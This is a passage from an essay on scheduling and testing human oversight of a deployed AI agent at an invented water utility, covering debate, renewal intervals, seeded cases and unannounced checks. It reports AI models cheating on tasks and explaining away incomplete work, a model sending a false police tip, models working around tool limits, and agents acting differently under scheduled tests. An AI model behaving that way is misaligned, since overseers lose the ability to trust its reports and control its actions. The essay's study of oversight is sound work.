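Experiments on persuasion give another reason for caution. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions made it up to 27% more so. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' statements less accurate.

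Unlike political opinions, quiz answers can be marked right or wrong, so a quiz can show whether a persuader misleads people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered people toward both right and wrong answers more often than human persuaders who were paid for success. Board members have more time than quiz takers and can check the records, so the effect on them may be smaller. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may be more persuasive.

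### What debate adds

Judges seem less likely to be misled by a persuasive advocate when someone else argues the other side. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about stories they had not read. When one person who had read the story argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time, judges were right in 74% of cases. When two such people argued for opposite answers, judges were right in 84%. A board that sees only the vendor's file is in much the same position as the judges who heard one side.

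Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, up from 60% without help. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that when the AI judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

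In the reading experiments, the debaters could quote from the complete story. The utility's records are incomplete because they omit any leak the agent didn't log. Two AI debaters working from those records could argue well and never mention such a leak. The opponent therefore needs to visit sites and call customers as well as argue.

### Keeping the agent away from its judges

The utility can limit the agent's influence by controlling what the board reads and when. In this invented schedule, members record their own judgements before they see anything that an AI system wrote:

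| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 | The board and the opponent receive the file, with AI-written material in a sealed appendix. The agent loses every means of contacting them. |
| 61–69 | Each board member reads a random sample of raw records and writes down the chance of a serious fault. |
| 70 | The opponent publishes the case for lapse. Members read it alongside the vendor's safety case and write down a second estimate. |
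| 72 | Members may open the appendix, where each summary appears beside the records it describes. They write down a third estimate. |
| 75 | The board votes and publishes its answer to the opponent. |

A member whose estimate drops between day 70 and the vote should name the record that justified the change. If the member can point only to a well-written explanation, the earlier estimate should stand. People also anchor on arguments from humans, so members make their first estimate before the opponent presents the case against renewal.

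The agent keeps working during the review, so the board may want to ask it something. A technician can ask the agent the question and add the answer to the appendix, where the opponent can challenge it. The agent does not need to know who its reviewers are. A separate service should store the logs so that the agent can't alter them, and the utility should treat any log entry in which the agent addresses the reviewers or argues for renewal as an incident.

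Board members could undo all this by asking a chatbot to summarise a 300-page file. The chatbot might run on the same model as the agent and leave out the same things. Members who need such help should use a different developer's model, check its summary against the records and tell the opponent which parts they relied on.

### Whether an AI system can be the opponent

An AI opponent would be cheap and could read every dispatch record. AI systems can also be good at recognising a specific danger. In the Claude Code test described earlier, Anthropic's auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

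But auto mode judged one command at a time, while an opponent has to decide which weakness in a whole safety case matters most. An AI opponent can also miss anything outside the records it searches, as Anthropic's agent missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident.

An AI opponent might cut corners too. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. It also noticed that the model often explained away an incomplete solution, for example by calling a problem "expected". Newer models may behave differently.

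An AI opponent with these habits might report checks it had not made, or dismiss a gap in the utility's records as normal. The utility should have a person repeat some of the opponent's checks. It should also prevent the opponent from sharing memory or communicating with the dispatch agent, so that the agent can't influence it.

For important reviews at Anthropic, METR recommends using several different language models, ideally with people verifying their judgements. This reduces the risk that the models collude or that a single model misses something important. The same risks are a reason not to rely on the agent's own model to argue against its renewal. Anthropic's August risk report, which was about Claude models, included a review by Claude. Such a review may help find errors, but it isn't independent.

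The sensible arrangement for the utility is a human opponent with AI assistants. The assistants can search the logs for delayed jobs and compare them with customer calls, while the opponent decides which findings matter and signs the case. The board can then question the opponent about it.

### When opposition becomes a ritual

A paid opponent's objections could become as much of a formality as the board's review. Someone who has to object every quarter will find something to object to, and the board will come to expect it. After a year, the opponent and the board might only be updating the same two documents each quarter.

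The opponent's case is useful only if it differs between safe and unsafe agents. Suppose the opponent finds a reproducible serious fault in 50% of the quarters when the agent has one, and wrongly reports one in 5% of the others. Such a finding raises the chance that the utility's agent has a serious fault from 5% to about 34%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 2.7%. If the opponent objects equally strongly every quarter, its objections leave the chance at 5%, and the board would be right to ignore them.

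The opponent should publish both the strongest case for lapse and a personal estimate of the chance of a serious fault. An opponent who thinks the agent is probably safe can then say so without weakening the case, and the board can tell whether the opponent is worried or just doing the job. The bonus for confirmed faults also helps, because the opponent can't earn it by repeating last quarter's objections.

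The board should answer each serious objection by citing evidence that it is wrong, citing a new test showing that the vendor has fixed the fault, or reducing the agent's authority enough to remove the danger. Saying that it has considered the objection does not count as an answer. If a serious objection remains open on day 90, the authority it concerns lapses.

A hostile or careless opponent could misuse that rule by raising dozens of vague objections just before the deadline. The utility could limit the opponent to five objections, each tied to a claim in the safety case and to a record or test that the board can inspect. It should replace an opponent who keeps submitting objections without checking them on site. If the replacement also finds nothing that changes the agent's authority or prompts a repair, the utility might do better to spend the $5,000 on inspecting more streets.

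## Choosing the renewal interval

Every renewal needs a board, a set of tests and an opponent, so an organisation has good reason to hold few renewals. But a fault that appears the day after one renewal can do damage until the next. A simple model can be used to estimate the interval that best balances the work of renewal against the damage from faults between renewals. Its figures are invented, so the factors that lengthen or shorten the interval matter more than the exact result.

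### The basic model

Engineers who look after machinery face the same choice when a fault gives no outward sign. As *An Estimation Method Using Periodic Inspection of Indicators* (2016) explains, the machine keeps running after such a fault, and inspectors discover it only at their next visit. The model describes this with five quantities:

- L, the number of new serious faults a year
- h, the harm that one undetected fault does in a year
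- c, the cost of one review
- T, the time between reviews, in years
- q, the catch rate

Suppose first that the reviewers catch every fault. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts for half an interval, T/2. If the reviewers can miss it, each miss gives it another full interval. A review with a catch rate of q needs 1/q attempts on average to find a fault, so there are 1/q − 1 misses beforehand. Adding these together gives

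mean undetected time = T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

The organisation pays for 1/T reviews a year, and each of the L new faults does harm until somebody finds it:

yearly cost = c/T + L·h·T(1/q − 1/2)

A longer interval reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal:

best T = √[c / (L·h·(1/q − 1/2))]

*Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) similarly combines the cost of inspections and replacements with the expected cost of hidden downtime.

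For the invented water-utility agent, suppose a full review costs $200,000, a serious fault arises once every five years (L = 0.2, or about 5% a quarter), and an undetected fault causes $20 million of harm a year. The last row of the table uses the catch rate of the Claude Code testers described earlier.

| Catch rate | Best interval | Yearly cost at that interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.8 months | $1.3 million |
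| 80% | 3.1 months | $1.5 million |
| 50% | 2.2 months | $2.2 million |
| 13.6% | 1.0 month | $4.7 million |

Both costs are much larger than in the utility's earlier examples, where the board, tests and opponent cost $27,000 and a serious fault did $1 million of harm a quarter. The earlier figures give similar intervals (3.1 months with a perfect catch rate and 1.8 months with a 50% catch rate) because the interval depends on the ratio of the two costs.

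The square root also limits the effect of errors in L, which helps because nobody knows L. If faults are four times as common as the utility thinks, the best interval is half as long, and a utility that kept the longer interval would pay 25% more than it needed to. The catch rate has a larger effect on the total cost. A board that catches half of all faults costs about $900,000 a year more than a perfect one, even if each meets at its own best interval.

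The cost of a review should include the cost of mistakenly refusing safe agents. If the board refuses 10% of safe agents and stopping an agent costs $400,000, these mistakes add about $38,000 to the expected cost of each review. Stopping costs less for a utility with a good fallback, so it can afford to review its agent more often.

### How fatigue changes the answer

The basic model tells a weak board to meet more often. This could be bad advice if frequent meetings are part of the reason the board is weak, as they might be given how the testers' catch rate fell over a session. The model can allow for fatigue by making the catch rate depend on the interval:

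q = 0.8 × [T/(T + k)]²

Here k is one month. The catch rate approaches 80% when reviews are far apart and drops to 20% when they are a month apart. With the same invented costs, the results are:

| Interval | Catch rate | Mean undetected time | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3% | 8.1 months | $13.1 million |
| 1 month | 20% | 4.5 months | $3.9 million |
| 2 months | 36% | 4.6 months | $2.7 million |
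| 3.4 months | 48% | 5.4 months | $2.5 million |
| 6 months | 59% | 7.2 months | $2.8 million |
| 12 months | 68% | 11.6 months | $4.1 million |

Fatigue lengthens the best interval only from 3.1 to 3.4 months, but it raises the yearly cost by about $1 million. Below about 1.3 months, shortening the interval leaves faults undetected for longer, because the attention lost to fatigue outweighs the benefit of extra meetings.

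That reversal depends on the square in the formula. Without the square, the best interval stays at 3.1 months, and faults last less time as meetings become more frequent. Extra reviews make faults last longer only if halving the interval cuts the catch rate by about half or more. Nobody seems to have measured whether a renewal board tires that quickly. The one-month value for k is also only a guess, and if k were three months, the best interval would be about five months.

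Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar result for people who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time. Fixed rules and a language model scored 125 coding actions for risk, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a certain capacity C, then got worse with each further action:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

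Here r is the reviewer's reliability and ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far. With a capacity of 25, reliability falls to its minimum of 20% at the 65th action. At that capacity, the safest policy was to send the reviewer 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when sending everything. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy was to send 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when sending everything.

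Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The simulated reviewer also never rests, while a renewal board has weeks between meetings. Two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking, so the simulation doesn't cover the habit of approval that people may form when nearly everything is harmless. It shows that an organisation can ask for too much review, but the water utility can't use it to set a limit.

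### Faults that no interval can reach

In the basic model, the board misses a fault by chance and could still catch it at the next meeting. But a board with a blind spot will miss the same kind of fault at every meeting.

Safety engineers have a formula for this. An emergency valve in a chemical plant may sit unused for months, during which nobody knows whether it would close. Engineers therefore operate the valve at regular intervals to reveal hidden faults, which is called a proof test. If the test reveals every fault, the average chance that the valve is out of order when needed is half the fault rate times the interval, according to Control Global's *SIS*. For a fault rate of 0.2 a year and a three-month interval, that is 2.5%. As in the renewal model, the formula includes a half because a fault starts, on average, midway between tests.

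Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from a maker of control equipment, gives a version for tests that can't reveal everything:

average chance of failure when needed = ½·PC·λ·T + ½·(1 − PC)·λ·T_L

PC is the share of dangerous faults that the test can reveal, λ is the rate at which such faults arise, and T_L is the lifetime of the equipment. The second term does not contain T, so testing more often does not reduce it.

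Suppose that 20% of the invented agent's serious faults fall in a blind spot, that the board catches all the others, and that the utility replaces the agent after two years:

| Schedule | From faults the board can find | From the blind spot | Total share of time with a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal every three months | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Renewal every month | 0.7% | 4.0% | 4.7% |
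| Renewal every three months, and a yearly examination that covers the blind spot | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

One examination a year by a different method therefore achieves more than eight extra renewals. At $20 million a year, the blind spot costs the utility $800,000 a year without the examination and $400,000 with it. Blind spots also make the best interval slightly longer, because each ordinary review can find fewer faults.

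Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* explains that a fault the test can't reveal may stay hidden for a system's whole life unless a real emergency exposes it or a scheduled overhaul completely renews the system. For the utility's agent, the emergency might be a severe freeze. Rotating the board's members partly serves the purpose of an overhaul, but new members who read the same records can still miss a leak that was never recorded.

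Engineers have practical reasons to accept incomplete tests. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Testing and Maintenance* that nobody wants to start a fire on an offshore platform to see whether the detectors work. They add that a test can create faults, either by stressing the equipment or because somebody makes a mistake when restoring it. The utility runs a similar risk whenever it rehearses the fallback. An urgent job could be lost in any handover between the agent and the dispatchers, so monthly rehearsals could cause some of the harm they are meant to prevent.

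### What can happen between reviews

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run for the Philadelphia police. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not forbidden filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

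Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The website had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator acted on it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police calling the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic stopped the automated process when it found the tip and added another check for future tests.

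Reviews held every 90 days have an 80% chance of falling within any given 72-day period, compared with about 20% for yearly reviews. A quarterly review could have found the problem sooner, but only if someone had looked through the forms the model had sent, and it could not have prevented the tip. In the renewal model, harm builds up steadily while a fault lasts, as it does when an agent keeps ignoring leaks in one district. A false tip does most of its harm immediately, so a rule that blocks forms before the model can send them is better protection.

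Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw, worked around a token or fee that protected data, or used link-shortening services to get past a limit on a tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, but they are still useful to a renewal board because a workaround that did no harm on one website may cause harm on another.

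The world around an agent can also change between reviews. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model had become the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

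AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the public would not get the same performance.

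Forecasts of this progress also became outdated quickly. AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length grows by about 56% in a quarter and almost sixfold in a year.

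These results concern attackers' tools rather than faults in a maintenance agent, but they still matter to a water utility. In WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), an Illinois lawmaker says that AI systems have already been used in an attack on a municipal water and drainage utility. If the agent's safety case assumes that outsiders can't forge a sensor reading, new attack tools can make that assumption false even if the agent hasn't changed. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A board that met once a year could have been relying on such an analysis when the advice came out.

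AISI published its two results almost eight months apart, and neither followed the utility's renewal schedule. Rechecking only the security claims after such a result, and leaving the rest of the case until the next renewal, would take less work than reviewing everything more often.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

In the basic model, the best interval is proportional to the square root of the cost of a review. If the utility's $200,000 review cost 20 cents and caught just as many faults, the best interval would shrink by a factor of a thousand, from almost four months to about three hours. This is a good reason to automate any check that software can do well.

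In 1989, Cary Gray and David Cheriton addressed a related trade-off when they proposed leases for computers that share files. With a lease, a server lets another computer rely on its own copy of a file for a short time. Until the lease ends, the server can't let anyone change the file without that computer's agreement. If the computer crashes and can't answer, the server only has to wait for the lease to expire. A shorter lease reduces that wait but requires more renewal messages. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases, of around ten seconds, worked well.

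A lease can be that short because renewing it takes only a message, and nobody has to judge whether the computer is using the file wisely. A heartbeat doesn't need human judgment either, so an AI agent can have one every ten seconds as well as a human renewal every three months.

Automatic monitoring can reduce the work left for the board. If a monitor immediately caught half of the agent's serious faults, L would halve for the board, and the best interval at a catch rate of 80% would rise from 3.1 to 4.4 months. But the faults that get past the monitor are probably harder to find, so the board's catch rate may fall. A board that hears "no alarms" every quarter may also become less careful. The utility should measure both effects before using monitoring as a reason to meet less often.

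Some reviews are not worth the effort. If the agent can only rank jobs for dispatchers who check the list, even a serious fault does little harm before someone corrects it. A full board meeting every three months would prevent too little harm to justify the time it takes from people who also judge more dangerous systems. Before adding a review, the utility should identify a decision that the review could change. If there is none, a written record of what the agent did is enough.

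A periodic report is more likely to be worth reading if it contains new material. In a post on thezvi, a blogger who had been sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports welcomed the August 2026 report because the company had revealed a lot of new information. The post describes 186-page documents of almost entirely new material. A renewal file of that length with only five changed pages would be much harder to read carefully, so the utility's file should mark what is new since the last renewal.

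### Intervals in current law and practice

Existing rules for frontier developers combine fixed dates with reports after certain events. Illinois has the most detailed schedule. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties begin a year later. WTOP News reports that New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for its law to apply.

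The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

| Schedule | Fixed dates | Events that require something sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Review of the safety framework and independent audit every year; summaries of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A new or substantially modified model; a critical safety incident |
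| EU code of practice | Framework reassessment every year; report updates every six months for the most capable models | Significant changes to a model or its risks; a serious incident |
| Anthropic's policy | Risk report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model |

Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so a yearly audit alone would be too slow. Illinois partly makes up for this with reports on new models. The summaries are quarterly, although the developer can propose a different schedule. Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026 and another in August, roughly the longest interval its policy allows. It also publishes a separate document with each new model.

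Under all of these schedules, a developer can miss a date and keep its model in use. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which is small for a developer that earns more than $500 million a year. TechNet, an industry group, objected during the debate that the audits would force private firms to make highly subjective judgements. That concern is fair when auditors have no agreed standard, but a longer interval would not make their judgements less subjective.

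The wording of the event-based duties affects which events developers must report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides that it has modified a model "substantially" enough to report. A company can therefore avoid some reports by setting a high threshold. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, and would not have included the false tip in Philadelphia. It covers deaths and injuries after a loss of control or a theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in ways that clearly increase such a risk.

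A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, or within 24 hours of discovering it if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither deadline limits how long the developer may take to discover the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip and another nine to report it, so a strict reporting deadline would have removed only about a tenth of the delay.

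### Reviews triggered by events

Engineers can schedule inspections of bridges and offshore structures in several ways. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) describes inspecting at fixed times, when the estimated chance of failure passes a limit, or when a sensor reading does. Studies found that, for a single component, simple rules such as a regular interval or one fixed limit cost about as much overall as schedules from far more complex calculations.

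That is encouraging for a small utility, but engineers know much more about how steel corrodes than about how AI agents go wrong. Corrosion usually gets worse gradually, whereas a model update can introduce a fault suddenly. A regular interval is therefore safer for an AI agent if certain events can trigger an early review.

For the invented water utility, the events that already void the safety case, such as a change to the model, are the obvious triggers. The utility could add several others:

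- The vendor changes the agent's instructions, tools or permissions.
- An unannounced check finds a leak that the agent missed.
- Another utility restricts the same agent or refuses to renew it.
- Outside research shows that an attack the safety case calls impractical has become practical.

When one of these events happens, the authority it affects should be suspended until at least two board members have looked at the evidence. A planned change can wait for their approval while the agent keeps working in its old form. After an unexpected event, dispatchers take over the affected district or task. If the members do not decide within seven days, that part of the authorisation lapses. The vendor must report each event, but the board decides whether it counts.

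A triggered review may bring the expiry date forward but should never push it back. Otherwise the vendor could make a small change shortly before each renewal, pass a narrow review of that change, and postpone the full review indefinitely.

Too many triggers would bring back the fatigue that the interval was supposed to prevent. If the utility has six triggers that each occur twice a quarter, the board faces 12 extra reviews between renewals. It could combine minor events that have the same cause, or ask the vendor to group its updates. If repeated sensor failures send cases to the board, the utility should repair the sensors instead of raising the limit until no cases reach the board.

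### Checks that nobody expects

Fixed review dates are easy to prepare for. A vendor could assign its best engineers to the agent for the last month of each quarter, much as banks seem to have tidied up their accounts before strict examiners arrived. The resulting file would be accurate but describe an unusually good month. An agent that can recognise a scheduled test might also behave differently during it.

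Unannounced checks reduce this problem, but random timing increases the average time between the start of a fault and the next check. If checks come at completely random times, once a month on average, that time averages a month, compared with half a month for regular monthly checks. Random timing makes the wait longer because a fault is more likely to start during a long gap than a short one.

Choosing one random day within each calendar month is a good compromise. The average time between a fault and the next check is then 7/12 of a month, or about 18 days, compared with 15 for a fixed date. The vendor can't predict the day, but after the check it knows it is safe for the rest of the month, so the tester should occasionally make a second visit.

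At the utility, the tester could send the agent a few realistic leak alarms and have a crew inspect several sites where the agent has received no signal. Someone should warn the dispatchers' supervisor in case a test alarm would pull a crew away from a real emergency. Nobody at the vendor or in operations should know the date. The check can be short because it only has to show whether the agent behaves in an ordinary week as it did in the last renewal file. It doesn't have to support a renewal by itself.

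### A schedule for the water utility

In this invented schedule, quick checks happen often and the more demanding ones seldom:

| Check | When | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic comparison of sensor signals and customer calls with the agent's jobs | Every hour | A dispatcher investigates mismatches and can take a district away from the agent. |
| Unannounced check | One random day a month, with occasional second visits | An outside tester sends test alarms and a crew inspects several sites. |
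| Triggered review | Within seven days of the event | At least two board members decide whether the affected authority may continue. |
| Renewal | Every 90 days | The whole board decides on a complete new file. |
| Full examination | Once a year | People new to the agent test it with methods the board has not used. |

An organisation with many agents should spread their expiry dates over the quarter, so that the board doesn't have to judge them all in one afternoon.

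The schedule should also depend on what the agent is allowed to do. The next table applies the basic formula to the utility's earlier figures for the harm a serious fault does in a quarter: $100,000 for ranking, $1 million for sending crews and $20 million for operating valves. In each case, a review costs $27,000 and catches 80% of faults, and one fault occurs every five years.

| What the agent may do | Interval from the formula | Suggested arrangement |
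|---|---|---|
| Rank jobs for dispatchers to check | 8 months | Renew every six months, and drop the monthly checks. |
| Send crews | 2.5 months | Use the full schedule, with renewal every 90 days. |
| Open and close large valves | 17 days | Don't authorise this until separate equipment prevents dangerous pressure. Then use the full schedule. |

Harm rises 200-fold from the first row to the last, but the interval shrinks only 14-fold. The utility shouldn't simply accept 17 days for the valves, because under the fatigue formula above, a board that met that often would catch only about 11% of faults. Reducing the possible harm makes more sense. If the pressure protection limited harm to the level of sending crews, the renewal interval would again be about two and a half months.

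For sending crews, 90 days is slightly longer than the formula suggests, but fatigue is a reason for a longer interval, and the cost changes little in this range. The lapse plan also requires the file to be submitted 30 days before the expiry date, so with monthly renewals the utility would always be in the middle of one. Some evidence would also be out of date before the board finished reading it.

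If the board finds a serious fault but doesn't want to stop the agent entirely, it should reduce the agent's authority instead of scheduling another review in two weeks. That gives the vendor little time to fix the fault and the board little new evidence. The agent can earn the authority back at the next renewal.

After several quarters with no faults found, a vendor may ask for yearly renewals. In the fatigue example, lengthening the interval from three months to twelve would save $600,000 a year in review costs but add about $2.1 million a year in expected harm. To justify the change, the vendor would need evidence beyond its clean record that faults are much rarer than once in five years or do much less damage than the utility assumed.

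## Testing whether the review still works

The invented water utility's schedule includes five checks on the agent but none on the board. A board's ordinary decisions reveal little about whether its review works, as shown by the two boards that each renewed 95% of systems. Someone outside the board, such as the regulator that draws its members, has to test it with cases that have a known answer.

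A seeded case is a file with a known serious fault, slipped into the review to see whether the reviewers find it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test, which would measure how often company staff reject deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. Researchers have already planted faults to test the software that monitors agents, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review what the monitors flag. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related objection to a Google DeepMind safety case. The safety case assumed that people would oversee AI systems at least as well as they oversee employees, a level of oversight the review called "asserted, not demonstrated".

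### What each sign proves

An outsider can look at several signs of a working review, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Sign | What it can show | How it can be faked or mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded cases | How often the board refuses when it should | The planted faults are too easy, or somebody leaks them. |
| Faults found later that the board had the evidence to see | Misses in real decisions | Nobody looks for faults, or hindsight makes them seem obvious. |
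| Conditions attached to renewals | The board can change what the agent does | The board asks for things the vendor had already planned. |
| Questions asked | Somebody opened the file | Members repeat last quarter's questions and accept any answer. |
| Time spent | Members had a chance to read the file | The meeting runs long, but nobody checks the records. |
| Split votes | Members may be thinking independently | Members take turns dissenting when the result is not in doubt. |

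Suppose a serious fault comes to light in the utility's fourth district. The regulator can retrieve the last renewal file and check whether it contained evidence of the fault. Investigators who already know about the fault will find clues too easily, so the regulator should give the file to three outside reviewers who don't, along with files from two quarters with no known faults. If the reviewers find the fault, the board probably should have too. This method can't detect missed faults that never come to light.

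*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but provide little of it. It recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes. For the utility, that means checking the dispatch records to see whether the agent's behaviour changed after the board imposed a condition.

Reviewers can easily fill in the required paperwork without doing a real review. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024), an expert described a company that required reviewers to write a note for each permission they approved. One reviewer typed question marks into every box. Reviewers' speed and confidence are also poor guides to whether a review works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display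 for people checking an AI agent's work. With the display, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

The weaker signs are more useful for exposing a bad board than for confirming a good one. The review has failed if access logs show that nobody opened the file, but members who spent four days on it may still have read the wrong pages.

### Fictional weapons in airport luggage

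Airports have long used seeded cases. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. The method measures detection and also makes threats appear more often, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

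*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million threat images projected into X-rays of bags, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags. The study compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the items in 79% of these tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

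The scores therefore help to compare screeners, but they overstate how well screeners find real items, because detection was higher for projected threats than in the covert tests. Some projected threats are easy to recognise as fake. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 24% of the images contained visible errors, such as a weapon seeming to pass through the heel of a shoe.

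Screeners also detected a larger share of projected threats over the four years. They may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. As scores approached the maximum, they became less useful for telling screeners apart. For about 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners, each screener had to be shown 93 projections at first and 189 by the last half-year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

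Buser and colleagues also advise against dropping covert tests. Once the system has confirmed that a bag contains no fictional threat, a screener may wrongly assume that the bag contains no real threat either. A renewal board could similarly relax after finding a planted fault, so it should always finish reviewing the file.

### A fake study sent to real boards

American institutional review boards, which decide whether medical experiments on people may go ahead, are a closer precedent than screeners because they judge a whole file, as a renewal board does, rather than one image at a time. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, invented a company and a medical device and asked three boards to approve a study of the device. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) concluded that the review system was vulnerable to manipulation.

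The investigators had given the device several features that official guidance lists as signs of significant risk. According to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, two boards rejected the study, and one reviewer called it "the riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, Coast IRB, approved it, and Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* reports that the vote was unanimous.

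One miss would normally be weak evidence of a board's catch rate, but this one was stronger because the danger was obvious enough that both other boards rejected the study.

### Building a realistic seeded file

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, has made hundreds of fake cases to test its analysts. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that analysts completed 901 of them between 2015 and 2018 and recognised 51 as tests. The analysts noticed handwriting too neat for a police officer, consecutive case numbers, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. Staff then made their handwriting messier and used evidence that the police were about to destroy.

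For the invented utility, the most realistic method is to take the faulty copy of the agent suggested earlier, which ignores faint sensor readings, run it in a simulation and build the file from its records. This avoids having to edit thousands of entries by hand and produces the side effects of the fault, such as late repairs and repeated customer calls. The regulator should then check that the file

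- contains enough evidence for a careful board to find the fault,
- resembles real files in its length, gaps and ordinary mistakes, and
- has a fault serious enough to justify refusal.

Some of the planted faults should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions. A seeded renewal file could omit the test results for one district but keep the claim in its summary that the agent is safe everywhere.

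A separate group should check that each planted fault is fair. *Tampered ML* (2026) showed people an original experiment design next to an altered one and asked which was sounder. It then revealed the planted flaw and asked whether the flaw was fair and important. Dispatchers from another region could judge two versions of a renewal file in the same way.

A board's score depends heavily on how hard the faults are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A regulator could therefore make a board look better or worse by changing the size of the faults. It should use a similar mix of easy and hard cases each year and publish the results for each level of difficulty.

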